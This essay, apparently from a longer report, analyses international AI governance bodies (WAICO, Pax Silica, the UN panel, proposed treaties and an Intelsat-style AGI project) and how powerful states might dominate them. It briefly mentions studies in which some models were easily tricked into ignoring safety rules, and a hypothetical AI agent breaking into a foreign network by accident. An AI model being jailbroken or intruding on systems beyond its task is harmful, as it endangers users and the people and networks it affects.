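It would look more like distortion if governments had changed their answers after being offered loans or chips, or if the countries most dependent on one power had ranked capacity-building higher than equally poor but less dependent countries did. Researchers could check for both if each government's submission were public.

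The other groups' ranking is not automatically more impartial, because it reflects the views of the organisations and people who took part, not of a representative sample of humanity. Delay harms patients most where doctors are few, but those patients may also be less protected if a dangerous system fails. A government that ranks safety second may still consider it important. Giving equal weight to equal interests requires comparing these harms, which a list of priorities cannot do.

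Distortion may be more likely in how countries meet the need than in how they rank it. McNeil points out that a country can build its own data centres and still depend on Nvidia's chips, Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services and OpenAI's models. Chinese chips and models would create the same kind of dependence on China. McNeil quotes the Panel's warning that countries relying on foreign systems may gain access to AI "while losing practical control".

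The Panel has not simply followed the governments' ranking. In June, developing countries asked it for concrete recommendations on access and finance, and the co-chairs declined. Its first brief was about loss of control, and other briefs under discussion at the time concerned the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments. India had asked for equal attention to AI's benefits, and could fairly complain if the next few briefs were all about dangers.

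Governments can set priorities more formally in 2027. The July 2025 draft of the resolution called for them to negotiate a declaration on international AI governance. The adopted text asks only for consultations, led by the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, to reach a common understanding of priority issues. These consultations must take into account the summaries of earlier Dialogues and contributions from other groups. If safety ranks high in those documents but is missing from the governments' text, the drafts and delegates' statements would show who removed it, provided that the co-chairs publish them.

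## AI bodies led by China or the United States

China voted for the UN's Scientific Panel and the United States against it, but both lead AI groupings outside the UN. A founding state has advantages in its own grouping that no state has in the General Assembly. It writes the first draft of the rules, decides whom to approach and often pays the first bills. Someone has to start an organisation, so these advantages are not capture. But a founder may get what it wants without diverting the body from its stated purpose, so the purpose and the rules need as much scrutiny as the later decisions.

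### From a proposal to 38 founding members

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. President Xi Jinping promoted the idea that autumn at the summit of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that Xi announced the organisation the next day and presented it as an answer to the call of the Global South.

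Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) names them as Dominica, Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By 9 November, the foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, according to Xinhua.

SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China, lists WAICO's first 37 countries by region in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. It counts 16 in Asia, including Russia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. Experts at a dialogue that Tanner and colleagues summarised said correctly that no Western country had signed, but they also described WAICO as having few African participants, although ten of the original 29 signatories were African. SESEC also quotes a Chinese estimate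 that the 37 countries have nearly half of the world's people. By standard population figures, the share is closer to two-fifths, and more than two-fifths of those people live in China.

China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua, and the foreign ministry said China was the first to do so. Vesti, a Russian state news outlet, reported on 18 November that Russia's government had accepted it too. The treaty takes effect after three ratifications, so it needs one more.

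### How WAICO decides and who pays

The text of the treaty is public, and Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, describes its main articles. WAICO's Council makes decisions, and its Secretariat carries them out. The Council can make decisions only when two-thirds of the members are present. It decides by consensus if it can, and otherwise by two-thirds of the members present and voting.

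| Members | Needed for a quorum | Votes to pass with a bare quorum | Votes to pass with all present | Votes to block with all present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

These figures assume that everyone present votes for or against. Magliveras puts the number needed with 29 members at 13, but two-thirds of 20, rounded up, is 14. He also warns that one vote could carry a decision if WAICO had only three members and two attended. That could happen only if the other member present abstained and the Council, like the UN General Assembly, did not count abstentions as votes.

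Once all 38 have ratified, China will have one vote, the same as Dominica, and no veto. It would need 12 allies to block a proposal in a full meeting. China therefore has far less formal control over WAICO than the United States has over the IMF.

The early period is riskier. If WAICO started with China, Russia and one other member, any two of them could outvote the third. The Council must adopt rules of procedure and financial regulations, set the scale of contributions, and approve new members. A Council of three could settle much of this before most of the founders had a vote, and later members would need a two-thirds majority, or everyone's agreement, to change it. Waiting for more ratifications before adopting the main rules would remove most of the danger and cause little delay.

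Members' annual dues will follow the system of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail, which sorts countries into ten contribution classes plus one for the least developed. The Council may also consider how developed a country is and what it can afford. Beyond dues, WAICO can accept money from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals. Under Article 9, the Council must approve these gifts, and they must not distort WAICO's purposes or functions.

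The second condition is a useful safeguard, but the Council decides whether a gift meets it, and its members may want the money. A Chinese technology company could offer to pay for a programme that trains officials to use its models, and every member might vote to accept because the training is free. If an American company made the same offer, comparing the Council's two decisions would be a good test of its impartiality.

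WAICO may also earn revenue from "cooperative projects", which Magliveras takes to mean that it could sell services to members and others. World Bank staff raised Saudi Arabia's score while the Bank was selling advice to the Saudi government. WAICO's staff could face a similar temptation if they had to assess a paying customer.

Hosting WAICO in Shanghai gives China some influence that does not depend on votes. A host government controls visas, and local staff may hesitate to offend it. The United States has the same advantage as host of the UN, and in 2025 it refused visas to Palestinian officials who planned to attend the General Assembly in New York. Soon after the signing, SESEC reported that WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance. It would be a warning sign if WAICO had staff on loan from Chinese ministries who expected to return to those ministries.

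### China's case

China justifies WAICO first by pointing to the countries left out of other bodies. In November, Economic Daily (2026), a state-run newspaper, wrote that AI governance was badly fragmented and that developing countries were seriously under-represented in it. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), published by CISS, an institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, likewise credits WAICO with strengthening the Global South's voice. Much of this is true, since the G7 has no African or Latin American member and most countries lack the data centres to develop advanced AI.

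The treaty opens membership to all states and does not require them to share particular values. Xinhua reports that WAICO's first priority is to build members' capacity through training, joint research and technical cooperation. Its second is to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and its third is to support the UN. According to the same report, joining does not stop a country from working with others and will not place "unnecessary" limits on its AI development.

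WAICO's promise to leave its members' AI industries alone makes it attractive to governments but weakens it as a safety body, because it will struggle to restrain the largest of those industries, China's. The treaty does list addressing AI risks among its purposes, and Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) notes that Xi has called for human control of AI, technological monitoring and emergency response systems. Article 3 limits WAICO to civilian AI. The UN's panel and dialogue have the same limit, so none of these bodies examines the military systems of China or the United States.

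China has also offered practical help, promising developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years and an AI-based weather warning system for 30 countries, according to Caixin Global. If the places were split evenly among only WAICO's 37 other founding members, each would get about 27 a year. That would help a small ministry but would not change who builds frontier AI. Chatham House reports that China plans to provide the training through cooperation centres attached to groups such as the African Union and BRICS, a bloc of large emerging economies. WAICO's Council may therefore have little say over who gets the training.

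### Votes, sales and human rights

Critics suspect that China wants a bloc of votes at the UN. Basu expects China to build agreement on AI inside WAICO and then use it to coordinate positions at the UN. WAICO's 38 members make up about a fifth of the General Assembly. If they voted together, their weight would depend on how many other states voted. They would supply less than two-fifths of the 97 votes needed for a majority of all 193 members. When the Assembly appointed the Scientific Panel, however, only 119 states voted for or against, so 60 votes would have been enough, and the bloc could have supplied nearly two-thirds of them.

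China had little need for WAICO to bring countries together on AI. Basu describes a looser group of some 80 countries and UN entities, chaired by China and Zambia, that meets to discuss building AI capacity. Many WAICO members already vote with China because they want the same things. To find out whether WAICO changes votes, researchers could compare its members' positions on AI before and after joining with those of similar countries that stayed out. A shift only among members, especially on subjects that matter more to China than to them, would be evidence of capture if researchers could also connect it to Chinese pressure or rewards.

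Another suspicion is that WAICO will be a sales channel for Chinese AI. Veronika Blablová, an expert quoted in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), thinks Chinese norms may spread through infrastructure and models rather than documents. Russia is also a member, and its deputy prime minister, Dmitry Grigorenko, said that membership would help promote Russian technology in foreign markets, according to the Russian business news agency Prime (2026).

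WAICO's matching service will offer a way to check this. Chinese models would win many contracts anyway because they are cheap and anyone can download them. If Chinese suppliers won 70% of the purchases members made on their own and 90% of comparable purchases that WAICO arranged, the first figure would reflect what buyers want. The extra 20 percentage points would need another explanation, which might be the Secretariat's choice of which offers to pass on. If both figures were 90%, Chinese companies would dominate, but WAICO would not be the reason.

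The commercial gain may also be smaller than critics assume. Alicia García Herrero, an economist quoted by CEIAS, says that a company can charge little for a model that anyone can copy, and that listed Chinese AI companies have been poor investments. Spreading such models would bring China less profit than influence over technical standards and habits.

The objection about human rights does not depend on capture. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, an organisation that defends free expression, argues that China promotes a norm of "cyber sovereignty", under which each state governs digital technology without much constraint from international human rights law. If WAICO spread that norm, it might do so with its members' full agreement, and giving those governments equal votes would not protect the citizens they put under surveillance.

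This is still a prediction about how WAICO will behave. The treaty's stated purposes include AI that is ethical, safe and non-discriminatory, so critics can hold WAICO to that standard. CEIAS also mentions studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier than Western ones to trick into ignoring their safety rules. If WAICO got its members to demand better testing, people would be safer in the countries where those models are spreading fastest.

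### Pax Silica

The US State Department coordinates the American grouping, Pax Silica, which deals mainly with supply chains. Ten new partners joined at its second summit, held in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026: Panama, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Chile, Argentina, Kazakhstan, the EU, and the EU members Germany, the Netherlands and Greece. Tanner and colleagues report that this brought the total to 24 signatories, and that more than a dozen affiliate countries also took part. The summit also produced a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, in which 35 countries, including the United States, endorsed a pro-growth approach to AI, nearly as many as have joined WAICO.

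| Question | WAICO | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposed it? | China, in July 2025 | The United States, which launched it in December 2025 |
| What is its legal form? | A treaty | A nonbinding declaration |
| Who has joined? | 38 founding members | 24 signatories, plus affiliates |
| Who may join? | Any state the Council approves | No public framework |
| Who hosts it? | China, in Shanghai | The US State Department coordinates it |
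| Who pays? | All members, plus gifts the Council approves | The United States, through the Pax Fund |
| How does it decide? | Consensus, or a two-thirds majority | It has no power to bind its signatories |
| What comes first? | Capacity-building | Secure supply chains |

WAICO gives its members more formal rights than Pax Silica gives its partners. A small state in WAICO can vote against China in the Council, object to a gift and cite the treaty in a complaint. Pax Silica partners have no comparable rights against the United States, but they have also promised less, because the declaration is nonbinding.

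The Pax Fund uses money that Congress had already provided for international technology security under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support American chipmaking. In July 2026 the State Department invited bids for three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million each, for a total of at most $150 million. Because the money is American, the United States can spend it on American priorities without diverting anyone else's contributions. Experts at the dialogue that Tanner and colleagues summarised thought the sum was small for the initiative's ambitions, and several asked what the initiative had to offer without a public framework or plan.

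The first project is a digital platform that would certify where chips, AI equipment and minerals come from and speed certified goods through customs. It will start with Panama's ports and, if it works, expand to other partners. Faster customs would help any honest trader, and reliable records could expose smuggled chips. But whoever issues the certificates could delay a rival's goods. The platform would be impartial if a Chinese exporter could get a certificate with the same evidence as an American one. If the rules excluded all Chinese goods regardless of their records, the platform would be a trade weapon, even if the United States and its partners found it useful.

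Taiwan's position is awkward in both groupings. WAICO is open to all states, but China does not recognize Taiwan as a state. Despite its importance in chipmaking, Taiwan is not among Pax Silica's 24 signatories, though it endorsed the principles in a separate joint statement.

Each power also describes its own grouping as a service to others and the rival's as a bid for control. American policy openly includes a competitive aim. The White House adviser Sriram Krishnan told an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, "We want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack" (quoted in Basu). The US AI Action Plan also aims to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. As a general aim, this fails the test of exchanging names, because it makes a proposal's origin a reason to resist it. An American official who would accept a testing standard from Japan but oppose the identical text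 from China is being partial, as is a Chinese official who would reject a sound standard because it came from the United States. The Action Plan's aim could in principle serve impartiality if American diplomats opposed only Chinese proposals that harmed other countries.

### Nineteen days without two models

An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary framework in which AI developers give the US government access to a model up to 30 days before its release. On 12 June, two weeks before the Pax Silica summit, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make the American company Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) calls the new arrangements a licensing system in practice, although the executive order expressly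 disclaimed any licence requirement.

Export controls can affect users at home as well as abroad. Under US law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even inside the United States. A company that cannot check every user's nationality may therefore have to close a model to everyone.

The government may have had good security reasons for the order, which applied to an American company at some cost to American business. Whatever the motive, hospitals, companies and ministries in other countries lost access to the models for 19 days, and their governments had no vote. The summit took place midway through this period. Tanner and colleagues report that many Pax Silica signatories have since sought reassurance that they will keep their access to American frontier models.

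An international body that relied on those models would have been in the same position. Suppose the 60 units of medical AI from the earlier example all run on one American company's model, which the body reaches over the internet. Each unit treats 1,000 people, so a similar order would halt treatment for up to 60,000. Even without a threat from the US government, the body's officials would know what it could do and would think of it whenever a decision affected American interests.

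China's leverage works more slowly, because many Chinese models can be downloaded. If half of the units ran on Chinese models that the body had copied to its own computers, treatment for 30,000 people would continue whatever either government did. China could not recall the copies, but it could withhold newer versions. Chatham House, citing the Financial Times, reports that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download the companies' models. A body that depended on Chinese updates would then have a reason to please China, much as one that used American services would have a reason to please the United States.

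Using this leverage also weakens it, because each time a government cuts off access, it gives its partners a reason to find another supplier. In CEIAS's collection, Blablová suggests that abrupt changes in American policy may make China look like the more predictable partner.

### The safety institutes' network

A body that tests frontier AI must examine the newest models, so it depends on the companies that build them and on the governments that can order those companies to refuse access. Older models are less of a limitation in medicine, where treating patients with last year's model is better than not treating them.

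The main international group of such testers began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the United States convened in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members included Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU, but not China. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name drops the word "safety" and describes the narrower technical job of finding out how to measure what AI systems can do.

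American pressure may have contributed to the change, but the evidence is inconclusive. Basu recounts that at a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance made clear that the United States wanted to win the AI race and saw concerns about safety as a hindrance. That June, the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But Britain had already replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name in February, and many governments were losing interest in the older term. Measurement is also essential to safety work. A list of the tests that members planned before the change and dropped afterwards, with a record of who asked them to drop each one, would be stronger evidence of American pressure.

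The American centre has an advantage whatever the network is called because, according to Tanner and colleagues, it has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. When it shares its findings with the other institutes, they all learn more than they could alone, but if it shares only the reassuring ones, the others may unknowingly repeat a biased picture. China has its own initiative, in which the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, called on organisations worldwide in July 2026 to pool their tests and testing resources. Its partners would need to ask whether they could examine the most advanced Chinese models before release and publish what they found.

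### Kazakhstan in both camps

Some countries have avoided choosing a side. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and signed WAICO's founding agreement three weeks later. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership at the launch and, according to Caixin Global, offered to host WAICO's regional office for Central Asia. WAICO's rules allow members to work with others, and Pax Silica's declaration on supply chains is nonbinding, so a country can easily join both.

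Belonging to both groupings can protect a small state from pressure if their benefits overlap enough. Suppose that either grouping alone would be worth 6 to Kazakhstan, but that both offer much the same training and computing power, so the two together would be worth only 8. Kazakhstan would then lose only 2 by being excluded from one, and neither China nor the United States could demand much by threatening to exclude it. If instead it got chips through one and models through the other, and each was far more useful with the other, the two together might be worth 15. Kazakhstan would then lose 9 by being excluded from either, compared with 6 if it had joined only that one, so dual membership would give both powers more leverage.

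The arrangement also lasts only as long as both powers tolerate it. The United States could insist that countries receiving its chips stay out of Chinese AI projects, or China could reserve its best terms for loyal partners. Several experts in the dialogue summarised by Tanner and colleagues feared that WAICO and Pax Silica would together harden the division of AI governance into two camps. Countries that belong to both would lose the most from this division, so they have the best reason to resist it.

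### What two powers can settle alone

The United States and China also deal with each other directly. In September 2026 they agreed to open a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. They had an early opportunity to build on the agreement at the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November.

Direct talks between China and the United States have advantages. About 90% of the computing power in the Scientific Panel's figures is in these two countries, so a limit that both enforced would cover most frontier AI without a treaty among 193 states. A channel for reporting incidents could also prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network by accident, a prompt message might persuade China that the intrusion was not an attack. Experts in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the two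 powers cooperated on specific problems, such as incidents involving downloadable models or risks to the financial system.

Other countries could still lose from an agreement that both powers consider a success. For instance, the two might agree that their companies will stop releasing powerful models for anyone to download. This would make such models harder to misuse, but it would also take them away from clinics that cannot afford anything else. Suppose the agreement prevents 30,000 deaths from misuse, spread evenly over the world's population, but leads to 40,000 deaths in poorer countries that relied on the free models. About a fifth of the world's people live in the United States and China, so the agreement would prevent about 6,000 deaths in those two countries and cause a net increase of about 16,000 deaths elsewhere.

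| | United States and China | Everyone else | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented | 6,000 | 24,000 | 30,000 |
| Deaths caused | 0 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Net result | 6,000 lives saved | 16,000 lives lost | 10,000 lives lost |

Both governments could sign this agreement in good faith, because it makes their own citizens safer, and still leave the world worse off. If the models were twice as dangerous, the agreement would prevent 60,000 deaths, and the rest of the world would be better off by 8,000 lives. Leaving other countries out of the talks does not make the result partial. But the two negotiators do not need to work out which case applies, because they gain in both.

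Third countries also depend on what the two powers choose to tell them. If an American company's system damaged computers in Kenya, a bilateral channel would not require anyone to tell Kenya. The two governments might even agree to overlook each other's incidents, to protect their leading companies from public criticism and new rules. This would be hard to detect, because the rival that normally has the strongest motive to expose a failure would have agreed not to.

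## Designs meant to limit domination

Several groups have proposed stronger international bodies that could limit frontier AI or build it jointly. A powerful state would gain far more from controlling such a body than from influencing a panel that writes reports. Its designers therefore need to say who would control it and what would stop them from abusing that control.

### One laboratory for the world

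*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single secure facility that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of the valuable work people do. Member states would ban training runs elsewhere that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. They would order cloud companies to refuse larger runs, check on one another, and deny AI chips to states that stayed out or broke the rules. In return, they would share the facility's scientific results and eventually its profits.

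The MAGIC proposal suggests that the United States and China could champion the project, but it does not specify voting rules or who would appoint the director. This is a serious gap because a state that captured MAGIC would control the world's only frontier AI.

Hausenloy and colleagues propose a facility whose main protections against domination are open membership, a promise to share benefits, and a neutral site. But members might have little control over it. Under the proposal, security may require limiting who works on the most advanced research, and the facility would vet its findings before sharing them, even with members. A country with no staff inside could not tell whether the facility was keeping its best systems for favoured governments. Whoever ran the security checks could also use them to keep out a rival's scientists.

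The ban would depend on the leading states to police their own companies. If the United States left with its data centres intact, it could resume large training runs, while most other members would have no such runs to restart.

Miotti has since made a simpler proposal, a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti, 2026). A ban would leave no joint laboratory to capture, but someone would still have to decide who had violated the ban.

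### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues' *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023; listed among many proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, 2025) proposes a less intrusive plan. An international organisation would certify countries rather than companies, by checking whether each country's AI regulation met a common standard. Other states would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, much as states can refuse flights from places that fail ICAO's standards.

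This plan leaves inspection to national regulators, so governments would have to expose fewer secrets and would have less reason to stay out. But each government could also be lenient with its own leading companies, and the certifiers might not notice.

The penalty would also affect states unequally. A small country that lost its certificate would lose its export markets, but its trading partners would hardly be affected. If the United States or China lost one, its partners would have to give up many of the AI products they used. The certifiers would know this when judging an American or Chinese regulator. Publishing the criteria and every assessment would make favouritism easier to detect, but would not make other countries more willing to enforce a refusal.

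### A treaty run by two governments

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, has drafted agreements that would halt progress towards superintelligence. The latest full text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²². Frontier developers passed the upper limit long ago. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), about 30 models had used more than ten times that much compute by 2025.

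An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with only the United States and China as its first members. An earlier draft shared power much more widely. It appears in *Article III* on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superintelligence.

| Question | Earlier draft | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who sits on the council? | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China, which may add others |
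| How does it decide? | One vote each, usually by majority | All council members must agree |
| Who approves a short-notice inspection? | A majority of the council | All council members |
| What can other members do? | Set policy and the budget in a yearly conference | Join debates if the council invites them |
| Who pays? | All members, on a scale derived from the UN's | Council members |

Scher and colleagues defend the smaller council by arguing that it reflects where power lies and can change the rules quickly. It gives the two powers equal standing, but other countries have much less. Brazil, for example, would have to put every cluster of more than 16 H100 equivalents under monitoring, according to rules it had no vote on. If it refused to join, it would lose access to AI chips.

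MIRI could answer that superintelligence threatens Brazilians as much as anyone. That is the kind of reason Barry's test requires, but while it justifies the limits on AI, it doesn't justify Brazil's lack of a vote on them.

The council's voting rule also weakens inspection, because as Article III stands, either power could veto a short-notice inspection of its own data centres. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the draft uses as a model, an inspection by contrast goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's Executive Council votes to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the vote.

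Taiwan already lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear sites under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI, so that inspectors could enter the island's chip factories without anyone first settling Taiwan's legal status.

### Intelsat's American majority

All these plans need the consent of the state with the most to lose. Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, got that consent by giving the United States control at first and reducing it later. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes Intelsat's history.

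In 1961 the United States was losing the space race but led in communications satellites. President Kennedy announced a plan for a global system, partly to win influence in poorer countries. The telephone company AT&T was planning its own network, which officials expected to neglect those countries. Congress therefore created a separate private company, COMSAT, in 1962. The president appointed three of its 15 directors.

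The United States decided to work with other countries before it had consulted any of them. It kept the UN and developing countries out of the first negotiations because it expected them to demand one vote per state. The European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, realised they lacked the technology, and bargained together for the best terms they could get. The United States insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight to the Europeans.

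The result was the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966), which governments began signing in August 1964. Members voted in proportion to their investment quotas, which negotiators based on expected use. The estimates of use included long-distance domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii and Puerto Rico, which raised the American share. The United States began with 61% of the votes (Forethought gives 60.1%). New members' combined quotas could not exceed 17%, so the founders would always keep at least 83%, and the American share could not fall below 50.6% (83% of 61%).

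The United States could therefore decide ordinary matters alone. On 14 kinds of important decision, it also needed the support of partners with 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5%, so at least one European government had to agree. But for some decisions about the first satellites, the requirement dropped to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. The United States could then proceed without European support if Canada, Japan and Australia all agreed. In practice, the members took most decisions unanimously.

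COMSAT managed the system for the members. It had to buy the best equipment at the best price, and to spread contracts among member countries only when bids were equally good.

### How the American share shrank

The 1964 agreement was temporary and set a timetable for its replacement. Intelsat's governing committee had to submit a report on permanent arrangements by January 1969, and the report had to be "fully representative of all shades of opinion". The United States then had three months to convene a conference. The permanent arrangements had to be open to every ITU member and give all participants a chance to influence policy.

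The United States tried to make the interim period last as long as possible, which it could do because the interim agreement stayed in force until its replacement took effect. Negotiators had aimed to have the replacement in place by January 1970. Talks began in February 1969, a compromise from Japan and Australia broke a deadlock the next year, and the new agreement took effect in February 1973.

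| Rule | From 1964 | From 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American share of votes | 61% at first, and never below 50.6% | At most 40% |
| Important decisions | The United States plus 12.5% of the votes, or 8.5% in some cases | Four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all governors but three |
| Could the United States block them alone? | Yes | No |
| Manager | COMSAT | Intelsat's own staff, after a transition lasting until 1979 |
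| Assembly of all members | None | One vote per state |

Intelsat's 1973 voting rule, which JAXA's *Article IX* reproduces, dealt with domination and deadlock. If one governor's voting share exceeded 40%, the others split the excess equally. With 40%, the United States could still deny its opponents a two-thirds majority. But if all the governors except three agreed, they could act whatever their share of the vote, so the United States needed three allies to block a decision. Under the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), users also paid the same rates for the same type of service, and members' investment shares were based on their actual use of the system.

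Forethought explains the American concession as a trade. All sides expected the American lead to shrink, so the United States accepted less influence later in return for more at the start, when it could choose the type of satellite. It got the high-orbit system it wanted, whose simpler ground stations suited poorer countries and the armed forces. Intelsat covered the world by 1969 and kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade.

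Intelsat shows that a leading state can accept dilution of its power, but the promise in the treaty may not have caused this, since Europe's bargaining position was improving anyway. Agreed reforms at other bodies, such as the IAEA and the IMF, have stalled for years. Stix warns that institutions are difficult to change once they exist. Intelsat avoided this problem by making its first rules explicitly temporary. A stricter design would end the interim rules on a fixed date, so that the leading state could not gain by stalling.

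Wealthy members' support did not last. Cables and regional satellites brought prices down in rich countries, while Intelsat's ban on price discrimination passed the savings on to poorer ones. The end of the Cold War also removed much of the American interest in winning over developing countries. Members privatised Intelsat in 2001. By October 2024, the satellite company SES was planning to buy it for $3.1 billion, according to Communications Daily's *SES/Intelsat Deal Sees Suggestions of C-Band Conditions* (2024).

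### An Intelsat for AI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this model and describes itself as work in progress. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI. Outside the project, members would stop training frontier models for AI research.

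The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models would share 10%, and new members could buy the remaining 23%. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or deciding what values it should follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

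The founders' test is important because companies could buy equity but not vote. If companies bought all of the 23% on sale, governments would hold the other 77%, and the United States, with its 52%, would have 67.5% of the votes. That is more than two-thirds, so only the founders' test would still restrain it, and the draft treaty in the proposal's appendix leaves that test out.

The plan also has physical safeguards against an American takeover. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and six would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. These measures could stop the United States from taking a stored model. They would protect less once the model was running, because a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to use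 them, and half of the computing power would be in the United States. A kill switch also gives its holder bargaining power. For example, if New Zealand could shut down the project by itself, it could demand a favour in return for not doing so.

China could join later, but not as a founder, because Forethought assumes that the United States would not accept it as one. The United States would surely reject the same arrangement with the roles reversed, in which China held 52% and invited Americans to buy a small stake. Forethought concedes that the founding group is unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to put any international limits on American control.

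*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* argues for leaving AGI development to companies with shareholders in many countries, and that this is more practical if AGI arrives soon. Foreigners would then share in the profits. But they would still depend on the company's home government, which could cut off their access to the company's models, as the United States did with Anthropic's in June 2026.

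### Votes and budgets

Each safeguard covers only some ways of steering a body. Vote caps and double majorities address the most visible way, which is outvoting the other members. A double majority requires both enough votes and enough members. In the earlier five-member example, requiring three members as well as 51 votes would stop the United States from passing a rule with the support of only China or only the EU.

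A powerful state can still pay smaller members for their votes, as governments appear to do in the Security Council, and requiring the support of more states gives it a reason to buy more votes. High voting thresholds also risk deadlock, which in a body meant to restrain AI benefits whichever state is ahead in developing it. Intelsat's alternative rule, which allowed decisions to pass with the support of all governors but three, is a useful protection because it lets a broad enough group overrule the largest member.

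Assessed contributions, which members must pay according to a formula, stop a donor from choosing the projects it pays for. MIRI's earlier draft based them on the UN's scale, with a floor and a ceiling. But it also allowed voluntary gifts for safety research and for helping members use AI, and donors could earmark those gifts for particular projects. The founders could limit such gifts to an amount that the common funds can offset.

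Capping each state's share of the budget limits the damage if one refuses to pay, though no formula can make a government pay on time. If no state pays more than a fifth of the annual budget, a reserve of that size can cover the largest payer's share for a year. Under the November 2025 draft, the United States and China would fund the whole budget, and either could create a crisis by withholding its share.

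### Leaders, experts and dissent

A head who cannot serve a second term has less reason to please the governments that would decide on reappointment. The president of the European Central Bank, for example, serves a single eight-year term. Both MIRI drafts, by contrast, give the Director-General a four-year term that can be renewed once, and let the council recall the Director-General at any time.

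Limiting the head to a single term would not stop member states from dismissing the head mid-term, as the OPCW's members did to Bustani during his second term. The treaty would also have to list the grounds for removal and let a tribunal rule on a dismissal before it took effect. Even then, powerful states could block a candidate they expected to be difficult, or offer a cooperative head a good job afterwards.

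Requiring experts to declare their interests and step aside from decisions when they have a conflict (recusal) limits the influence of employers and investors on particular findings. Outsiders can check this only if the body publishes the declarations, which the UN's Scientific Panel had not done by July 2026. The body can still use company scientists' knowledge by letting them give evidence before they step aside. Recusal does not address how the body chose its experts, or the views they share because they trained in the same places.

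States can also recuse themselves, as they do when the OPCW's council considers a challenge inspection, but this works only if enough members remain. If the United States recused itself from a council of 15, 14 members could still decide the case, whereas on a council shared only with China, China would judge it alone.

Published dissents can show readers where experts disagreed, and they make it harder to weaken a finding quietly. Judges at the International Court of Justice may attach separate opinions to a judgment, and Intelsat's members had to include every shade of opinion in their report on its future. But governments can see from signed dissents which of their citizens failed to support them, so experts from the United States or China might dissent to protect their careers at home. Publishing the arguments and the number of people behind each, without names, would reduce that pressure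 but make conflicts of interest harder to spot.

### A host that is not a contender

A host government can refuse visas, pressure local staff and, in an extreme case, seize equipment. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore want MAGIC in a neutral country. They suggest Singapore, which has technical expertise, a stable government and good relations with both the United States and China. The IAEA is in Vienna and the OPCW in The Hague, so international inspectors are used to working from smaller states.

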